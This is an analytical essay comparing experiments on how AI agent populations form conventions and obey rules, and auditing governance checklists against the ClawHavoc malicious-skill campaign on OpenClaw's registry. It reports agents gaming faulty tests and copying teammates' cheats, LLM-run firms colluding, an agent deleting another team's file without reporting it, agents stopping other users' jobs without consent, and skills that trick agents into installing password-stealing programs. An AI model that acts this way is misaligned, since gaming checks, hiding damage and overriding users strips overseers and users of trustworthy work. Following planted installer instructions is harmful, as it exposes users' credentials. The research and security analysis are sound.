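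The agents reached order without a leader, but the letter they settled on is a convention in Lewis' sense, since an agent that switched alone would lose 50 points instead of gaining 100. The result is therefore weaker support for Parsons than it may seem. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and changed one that had not, which is enough for a group to settle on the same letter.

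A convention is therefore weak evidence of shared values, because agents would follow it whether or not they had any. Compliance against an agent's own interest is better evidence. In an invented example, an auditor thinks a seller in the translation market is as likely as not to hold a confidentiality standard. Seeing the seller use the common message format does not change the odds, because every seller gains by using it. But suppose the seller could leak a document profitably and without detection. If 90 per cent of sellers with the standard would keep the document private, but only 10 per cent of those without it, seeing the seller do so raises the odds that it holds the standard to nine to one.

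Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used a rival letter. The share needed to convert the rest depended on the model and on which letter the population started with, ranging from 2 per cent of a Llama 3 population (about one agent in 48) to 67 per cent of a Llama 2 population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any planted agents. The planted agents gave no reasons and could impose no penalty beyond a failed match, so these conversions do not support Dahrendorf's coercion model either. The experiments used arbitrary letters, random pairs and one model at a time, so the thresholds could be very different in a real market.

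### Keeping a rule when breaking it pays

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments using 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, so an honest agent had to accept a failure or report the fault.

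When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read their teammates' earlier submissions. When those submissions were all honest, 4 per cent of agents cheated. When they included a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated.

All these agents had received the same rule, so writing a standard into every agent's instructions does not make it binding. This fits Parsons' view that people learn which standards count from how others react. Warnings from teammates changed agents' behaviour, an effect nobody could establish on Moltbook. In one experiment, when an honest agent sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But when the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent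 when it had no label.

Marking cheats as rejected gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted label as permission, but also that any cheat in the record shows them a method that works. The second explanation helps explain why agents copied rejected cheats.

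Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated, so the habit barely passed between agents.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It kept to the rule to its own disadvantage, even though it could see that cheating worked, as an agent with an internalised standard should. But the standard must have come from training, because the team was setting the opposite example. The standard may also depend on the setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's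 tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

Models differ just as much when they work alone. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the safety company Gray Swan runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and records how often each one cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent of runs, so knowing who developed a model is not enough to predict how it will behave.

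At those rates, if the student in Porto switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent would go from cheating in about one in 125 runs to cheating in nearly two in three.

The gap between models depends on the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and treats its rates as minimum estimates because its monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's hacking tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent. That gap is much narrower than Gray Swan's, though the two organisations tested different models.

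### Fines against a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written prohibition with enforcement while the agents were running. Two agents manage firms that sell the same two products, and each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than the other. Every round, the agents choose how much to produce, and higher output lowers the price. Without any instruction to collude, such agents tend to divide the market, with each firm specialising in the product it makes more cheaply.

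The researchers ran each of three arrangements 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. The first had no rules. The second added a ban on collusion to each agent's prompt. In the third, a program monitored output and market shares, issued warnings, then fined firms and eventually suspended them. Each round, it also told the firms where they stood and how to recover. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became.

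| Arrangement | Mean collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Mean total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| **Written ban** | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| **Warnings, fines and suspension** | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The drop from 3.10 to 1.82 is 1.28 standard deviations, a large effect, and all six pairings of models improved. The ban made little difference on average. It lowered the score for two Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

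Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result without appealing to values. Fines deter a firm if *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its size, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose study they replicated, set production costs at 40 for a firm's better product and 50 for the other. With those costs and the study's demand figures, a competing firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its better product and limits output to the monopoly level, it earns 1,800, so Δπ is about 356. A first fine of 35 per cent takes 630 of the 1,800 and deters collusion if the chance of a penalty is above 56 per cent. A third fine takes the whole 1,800, so a 20 per cent chance is enough.

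However, the scoring measures how the firms divide the market, not what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of their better product and five of the other. With their demand figures, this gives a price of 57.50, lower than the 63.33 under ordinary competition, yet the 2026 scale would still class it as severe collusion. The ungoverned firms also probably earned less than they would have by competing. Two competing firms would together earn about 2,889 a round, so the ungoverned firms' total of 79,829 is less than they would have earned from 28 rounds of competition. A run probably lasted at least 30 rounds, since the agents could look back over that many. The fines changed behaviour, but it is less clear that they protected buyers or that complying cost the firms much.

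The program also based its penalties partly on the same measures the researchers used to score the outcome, and its notices gave firms feedback that the written ban did not. A fourth arrangement, with the notices but no fines, would have shown how much the penalties contributed. The experiment covers only two firms at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

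Written bans sometimes help. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that a detailed ban, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating on hacking tasks from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent across 22 models, although it increased cheating in four of them.

### One agent in charge

Fines make sense when agents gain by breaking a rule, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents that shared a goal and had no reason to work against one another. In their main task, a team builds a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, but the budget covers treatment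 for only 14, so the team cannot meet both targets and has to weigh cost against patients' lives.

Each team had a manager, which divided up the work, and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. The researchers tested five models and ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. Programs built by the ordinary team caught fewer cases than those built by one agent working alone. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was three points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models.

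These agents had the same model, the same stated goals and presumably the same values. A population could hardly have more consensus, yet they acted less safely together than alone. The programming agents kept to their own parts of the work, so often nobody tested the whole program, or an agent noticed that the program was missing sick patients and left the problem to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help.

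The experiments included two ways of assigning responsibility. In one, every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the other, the manager gave that responsibility to one programmer, the safety lead, and allowed it to change anyone's files. Telling every programmer it was responsible did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Appointing a lead usually did, though less consistently with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Having agents review one another's work was also ineffective, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

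| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent alone** | 24 points | 84% |
| **Group chat** | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| **Safety specification** | 15 points | 6% |
| **Safety lead** | 26 points | 76% |
| **Specification and lead** | 32 points | 62% |

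The nearest thing here to a shared standard is the safety specification, which the manager wrote and shared before the work began. It helped, and the researchers infer that it did so by making each programmer more cautious within its own part. It did not make anyone check the finished program, but the lead made sure that somebody looked at the whole. This would explain why the specification and the lead worked best together.

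The lead had authority but could not impose penalties and faced no opponents. Its success fits Parsons' idea of power, as a capacity to mobilise people for collective goals, better than Dahrendorf's idea that authority creates opposed interests.

The result also held for consulting work. Srinivasan and colleagues had teams of 11 or 12 agents write proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

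All the models came from Anthropic, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, classified the behaviour in the transcripts. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the results less well in the recommender task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

### One agent for each user

Unlike these teams, an open market has agents that work for people who want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a team in which each user has their own agent with a single agent that serves every user. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, normally running each scenario 20 times. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a software release.

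| What users shared | One agent for all (Opus 5) | One agent each (Opus 5) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget, 4 to 16 users** | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| **Release queue, 4 users** | 92% of the best possible result | 81% | A common order of priority, which raised the result to about 97% |
| **Clinic calendar, 17 to 52 agents** | 84% of cases handled successfully | 71% | Written booking procedures, which raised success to 95% |
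| **Group order or booking, 4 to 16 users** | Honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams | | A check that made agents read their messages first |

The comparison in the middle columns shows that separate agents often do worse, but it doesn't show whether they lack standards or authority. A single agent for everyone has no rivals and receives every user's request, and either advantage could produce its higher score.

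In the clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if staff moved someone less urgent, but agents often offered the patient a later date or advised them to go elsewhere. The researchers then told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on relevant information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the teams did better than the single agent, without a leader or penalties. This is the clearest success for a shared standard in any of these experiments. But following the standard required little sacrifice, because an agent that did so also got its own patient an appointment.

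The release queue required more of the agents, since the four users' changes could not all be finished before the deadline. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead as with one. Sonnet 5 teams also managed without a lead if the agents were told to drop the last change. The agents may have accepted the order as a fair standard or obeyed it because it came from the release manager. Parsons would say that legitimate authority involves both, so it is hard to count this result as evidence for either explanation.

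In the experiments with a shared computing budget, some lead agents controlled the only tools for changing jobs, while others could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the results of Claude teams of every size. Since the advisory leads could not coerce other agents, part of the benefit must come from having one agent work out a plan.

The same experiment came closest to Dahrendorf's picture of some members constraining others. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The total improved because some users lost work they had not agreed to give up, and a measure of group success does not count that loss as harm.

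In the group orders, written rules against overriding other users and paying too early helped Claude teams somewhat. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference. The main problem seems to have been that agents often placed an order before reading a message about what someone wanted. The researchers reran failed orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, a remedy that requires neither shared values nor a threat. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of ordinary reruns.

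Paliskara and colleagues used a Claude model to judge whether users' agents had consented, and did not check its judgements against human ones. They also tested the remedies mostly on Claude models, which may be more likely than other models to follow a written procedure.

### Standards or sanctions?

| Result | What it favours | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5.5 refused to copy accepted cheats** | Internalised standards | The developer supplied them, not the group |
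| **Written procedures improved the clinic** | Shared standards | Following them cost the agents little |
| **Fines reduced market division and a ban did not** | Sanctions | Only the fined firms received regular feedback |
| **One safety lead worked better than making everyone responsible** | Authority | The lead imposed no penalties and faced no opposed interests |
| **A lead improved use of the computing budget** | Authority | Leads that could only advise also helped |
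| **Agents settled on a common letter** | Cannot tell | Every agent gained by matching |
| **Accepted cheats spread through teams** | Cannot tell | The label could be a group norm, official permission or just a sign that the method works |
| **Agents followed a common order of priority** | Cannot tell | The order was both a standard and an instruction from someone in charge |

Shared standards worked best where an agent could follow them and still do well for its own user. The written ban on collusion conflicted with an instruction to maximise profit and had little effect. In the translation market, a published refund procedure might be enough to get honest sellers to handle complaints the same way, but a published rule against selling customers' documents probably would not stop a seller that profits from doing so, unless its model has a strong standard of its own against it.

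None of these experiments tested whether compliance lasts after enforcement ends, although Parsons and Dahrendorf would expect different results. Researchers could fine firms for 30 rounds, announce that the fines have stopped, and let the firms continue. If the firms immediately resumed dividing the market, they had complied only to avoid the fines. If they kept competing even though collusion paid better, that would be some evidence that they had internalised the norm. The researchers would also have to clear the agents' stored notes in some runs, since a firm might keep competing only because its notes still contained warnings about fines.

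## How the four functions compare with other governance checklists

The experiments tested one or two arrangements at a time, but someone who runs an agent registry has to choose among many, usually with little money. Governance checklists are meant to help with that choice.

A checklist is usable if it meets five conditions. Its items are distinct, so users don't count a problem twice or skip it because they assume it falls under someone else's item. It reveals gaps that other lists miss. It specifies what to build first and who is responsible for each item. Two people who apply it to the same facts reach the same answer. Different users will care about different conditions. A researcher comparing two markets needs raters to agree, while a maintainer with one engineer and one month needs to know what to build first.

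### The other lists

Elinor Ostrom published the oldest of the rival lists in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied common-pool resources, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and what one person takes is unavailable to others. Users had managed some of these resources themselves for generations, including the alpine meadows of Törbel in Switzerland and the canals around Valencia, although many economists expected users to ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took over. Ostrom compared these successes with cases where users had failed, and drew eight design principles from the comparison. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) later reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported.

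Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. According to the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, should limit risks before deployment, make people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) lists baseline tests and restricting agents to approved services among the controls. Singapore revised the framework on 20 May, adding practices and case studies on multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework itself, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, has a section on systemic and multi-agent risks.

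The American standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative is a programme of work and not yet a list of requirements. According to Ruan, it supports industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. A related concept paper covers how to authenticate agents, authorise their actions and record what they do.

Two other proposals concern the systems such rules would depend on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and co-authors, describes shared technical systems for tracing an agent's actions to a person or company, shaping how agents deal with one another, and detecting and undoing harm. Its examples include agent IDs, certification, incident reports and rollbacks. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes official registers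 of frontier models and autonomous agents, and markets in which private companies compete to provide regulation under government oversight.

### Ostrom's principles in Parsons' grid

Ruan assigns Ostrom's principles to the sixteen cells and finds that they fill eight: four under goal attainment, three under integration, one under adaptation and none under latency.

| Ostrom's principle | Ruan's cell | Another defensible cell |
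|---|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries on who may use the resource** | Membership and enforcement (I-G) | Normative base (I-L), which defines who may belong |
| **Rules that fit local conditions, with use matched to contributions** | Constitution (G-L) | Investment and capital (A-A) |
| **Users can take part in changing the rules** | Legislation (G-I) | |
| **Monitors who answer to the users** | Executive (G-G) | Membership and enforcement (I-G), which detects violations |
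| **Graduated sanctions** | Membership and enforcement (I-G) | |
| **Quick, cheap settlement of disputes** | Courts (I-I) | |
| **Outside authorities let users organise** | Interests (I-A) | Constitution (G-L) |
| **Nested layers of organisation** | Entrepreneurship (A-I) and administration (G-A) | |

Half of Ostrom's principles could reasonably go in other cells, which would change where the gaps appear. Ruan's summary of the principle about local conditions also omits that Ostrom wanted what people take from a resource to match the labour, materials or money they put in. Her list therefore covers funding, although Ruan reports the investment cell as empty.

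Eight principles could hardly fill sixteen cells, but that alone does not explain why the latency row is empty. Eight cells picked at random would miss all four latency cells only about 4 per cent of the time, and none of the alternative placements in the table puts a principle in that row either.

Ostrom's list of principles leaves out shared norms because she treated them as part of the setting, but they are part of her account of why communities succeed. In the long-lasting communities she studied, families had lived side by side for generations, expected their descendants to do the same, and cared about their reputations. They had detailed norms of proper conduct, and she counted norms that make monitoring and punishment easier as a form of social capital. Ruan similarly notes that research on common-pool resources assumes stable shared values.

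The norms Ostrom described were also more modest than Parsons' ultimate values. An irrigator near Valencia had to believe that taking water out of turn was wrong and that most neighbours would wait for theirs. Monitoring helps sustain that belief. Ostrom described many people in "Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms" (2000) as conditional cooperators, who do their part as long as enough others do. A farmer who sees guards catching cheats can keep complying without feeling like a fool. Monitoring therefore partly serves the latency function, even though Ruan files it under goal attainment.

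Ruan also cites the empty latency row as support from an independent tradition for the finding that markets neglect latency. But the row describes Ostrom's list of principles, not a market. An auditor who scored the village of Törbel itself would find families, a church and a grazing rule dating from 1517, all of which helped pass on the village's standards, even though the latency row for Ostrom's list is empty.

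The omission matters more for agents than it did in the Alps. The student in Porto can rename the translation agent or replace its model overnight, and the agent has not grown up learning what other sellers expect. Anyone who applies Ostrom's principles to an agent market should add an item on how newcomers learn its standards. Ruan finds that five governance frameworks, including those of Singapore and NIST, also omit the socialisation of new agents. Parsons' scheme is useful here because it raises the issue.

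A framework can fill more cells and still be less useful. Ruan rates the Council of Europe's convention on AI as strong in twelve cells, Singapore's January version in four and the NIST initiative in three. But the convention creates obligations for states and, as Ruan acknowledges, none for agents, platforms or protocols, so a registry maintainer would get more practical help from Singapore's framework.

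The scores also depend on inconsistent sorting. Ruan counts NIST's work on agent identity under adaptation and gives the initiative nothing for integration, but counts Ethereum's identity registries towards integration in the audit of OpenClaw. Here one author has put similar work under two functions, which is a different problem from disagreement between raters.

### The ClawHavoc attack

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, which had almost no security review. Attackers uploaded skills that posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and other tools. The skills came with instructions to first install a helper program, which stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency wallets.

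*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven attackers began releasing 386 more. Koi, another security company, made the campaign public on 1 February. Its *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign.

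The widely quoted figure of 1,184 comes from Antiy, although Ruan credits it to Koi. Antiy counted malicious packages in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including those already removed. Its analysis also covers skills that Koi placed outside the main campaign, such as a fake weather assistant, so the figure is better understood as a count of malicious skills on ClawHub than as the size of a single attack. Twelve accounts published all 1,184, and two of those accounts published 1,067, or 90 per cent.

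### What each list would have flagged

Several of these lists came out too late to help. Singapore announced its framework five days before the first malicious skill appeared, and the NIST initiative began after the attack. The comparison below assumes that an auditor had all of them in mid-January.

| List | Warning it would have given | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Ostrom's principles** | Almost anyone could publish, and nobody monitored the results | The registry's maintainers and users |
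| **Singapore's framework** | A firm's agents could load untested skills from an open registry | Each firm using OpenClaw |
| **NIST initiative** | Agents lacked adequate controls on identity and access | Developers of agents and protocols |
| **Chan and co-authors** | There was no certification and no system for reporting incidents | Whoever agreed to build them |
| **Hadfield** | Agents had no official registration, though publishers of skills might fall outside it | Governments |
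| **Parsons' sixteen cells** | Nobody checked skills (A-G), verified publishers (I-L) or certified quality (L-A), among many other gaps | The cells name nobody |

Checking ClawHub against Ostrom's principles would have been the most direct way to find the two weaknesses the attackers used. The principles fit ClawHub only by analogy, though, because downloading a skill leaves just as much for the next user. The attackers used up people's trust in the registry, not its supply of skills.

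A firm that followed Singapore's framework could have protected itself by blocking unapproved skills. Its staff would have known who was responsible, since the framework divides duties among senior management, product teams, security staff and users. But the registry would have stayed open to attackers, and people running OpenClaw at home would have remained exposed.

An auditor using the sixteen cells would have caught the problem too, because Ruan lists malicious skills and supply-chain attacks among the problems that the production cell solves. But the auditor would also have marked gaps in every other cell. Even in March, after ClawHub had started scanning skills, no cell had more than two of its four items. A maintainer with one engineer could not tell from such a result where to begin.

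Ruan's roadmap is meant to solve this, but none of its tiers includes the production cell. Its second tier does include certification, with security analysis, tests in an isolated environment and checks on where a skill came from. Certification involves much the same work as the production cell but falls under a different function, so the two cells overlap on the point that mattered most in January.

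### Should values have come first?

Ruan uses ClawHavoc to argue for Parsons' order, in which a body with written standards classifies a breach before other institutions respond to it. Ruan argues that ClawHub had no such standards, so it depended on outside researchers to judge that the skills were malicious.

ClawHub did depend on outsiders, but mainly to find the malicious skills. People could recognise password theft as wrong without a constitution. The OpenClaw community announced on GitHub within two days of Koi's disclosure that it had removed the skills by hand. The worse delay was the five days between the first malicious skill and the disclosure.

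Limits on new publishers would have helped more. If ClawHub had allowed each new account only five skills until someone reviewed them, the same twelve accounts could have published 44 malicious skills instead of 1,184. The attackers would have needed 237 accounts to publish them all. A determined group could create that many, so the limit would work better if each account also required a deposit or proof of identity.

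Reviewing every skill before publication would have taken more work. Koi reports that the registry grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 by 16 February, or over 500 a day. At ten minutes a skill, that would require about eleven reviewers working eight hours every day. Koi concluded that manual review cannot keep up. Reviewing only a new publisher's first few skills would take much less time, and software could screen the rest.

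Ruan concedes that missing identity rules may have been the earlier failure and proposes a test. If a later crisis begins because enforcement breaks down, even though everyone agrees on what counts as a violation, designers would have to reconsider putting values first.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found two skills published on 17 May with the same kind of false installation instructions as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. Everyone already agreed that such skills were malicious, but the checks failed to stop them. Two skills are weak evidence, but this case favours better checks over a new statement of values.

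Another skill that Unit 42 found fits Parsons' order better. It offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, but always sent users through referral links that earned the publisher money. Many legitimate websites earn commission too. A registry could have removed this skill because it fetched the links from a domain already known for other attacks. To deal with a similar skill on a clean domain, the registry would first have to decide whether a skill may profit from its advice without telling the user. Standards need to come first when people may disagree about what counts as harm, whereas they already agree that password theft is harmful and need a way to catch it.

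### What the response achieved

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three people had reported. Antiy considered this necessary but far from sufficient. On 5 February, Antiy found that 60 malicious skills from one account were still available and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total.

ClawHub then added automatic scanning, as Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. According to OpenClaw, the system scans every published skill, approves those it classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans active skills daily in case a harmless one changes. The company cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can use ordinary language to mislead an agent without containing any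 known malware.

Unit 42 reports that ClawHub removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. But new ones kept arriving. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen from 341 to 824. The additional 483 equal about 6 per cent of the registry's growth since the first audit, though some may have been older skills that it missed.

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, including one that its author had padded to a size many scanners skip. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after the researchers reported them. ClawHub still relied on outsiders to catch some of the harder cases, though five are too few to estimate how often its scanning fails. On 1 June, ClawHub announced further screening with Nvidia. These measures made the registry safer without a constitution, a membership system or a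 body to monitor values.

### One cell rewritten

Ruan defines the production cell as managing skill development, quality verification, and certification. An auditor could mark each part as present without learning whether users are safe. A usable version would describe the protection users should get and leave open how they get it.

| Part of the item | Production cell (A-G), rewritten |
|---|---|
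| **Function** | People can install skills from ClawHub without having their passwords, files or money stolen |
| **Observable outcome** | Each month, independent testers try 50 harmless imitations of known attacks on a standard OpenClaw installation that holds a dummy password. At least 48 fail to obtain it |
| **Acceptable alternatives** | Scanning, human review of new publishers, software that keeps skills away from passwords, agents that refuse unverified installers, or an independent list of approved skills |
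| **Responsible party** | The OpenClaw Foundation, through a named person who can suspend publication and pay for fixes |
| **Evidence of failure** | Three or more imitations obtain the password, or researchers find an available skill that uses a publicly known attack and works on a standard installation |

Testers measure what happens to the password, so it does not matter whether the registry, the software or the agent stopped the attack. The test therefore allows for Merton's functional alternatives, and two auditors with the same results should give the same answer. If each imitation had the same independent chance of being stopped, a system that stopped 99 per cent of them would pass almost every month, while one that stopped 90 per cent would pass about one month in nine. The testers would need to vary the imitations, since a scanner that misses one may miss every close copy.

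In January 2026, OpenClaw would probably have failed this item. The rewritten item would give ClawHub's scanner credit only if it protected users, whereas Ruan's audit gave it credit for running. The skills that appeared in May suggest that the scanner still let some known attacks through.

The item does not cover the skill with the referral links, which stole nothing. Referral links need a separate item, and the foundation would have to decide what a skill must disclose before anyone could test for it.
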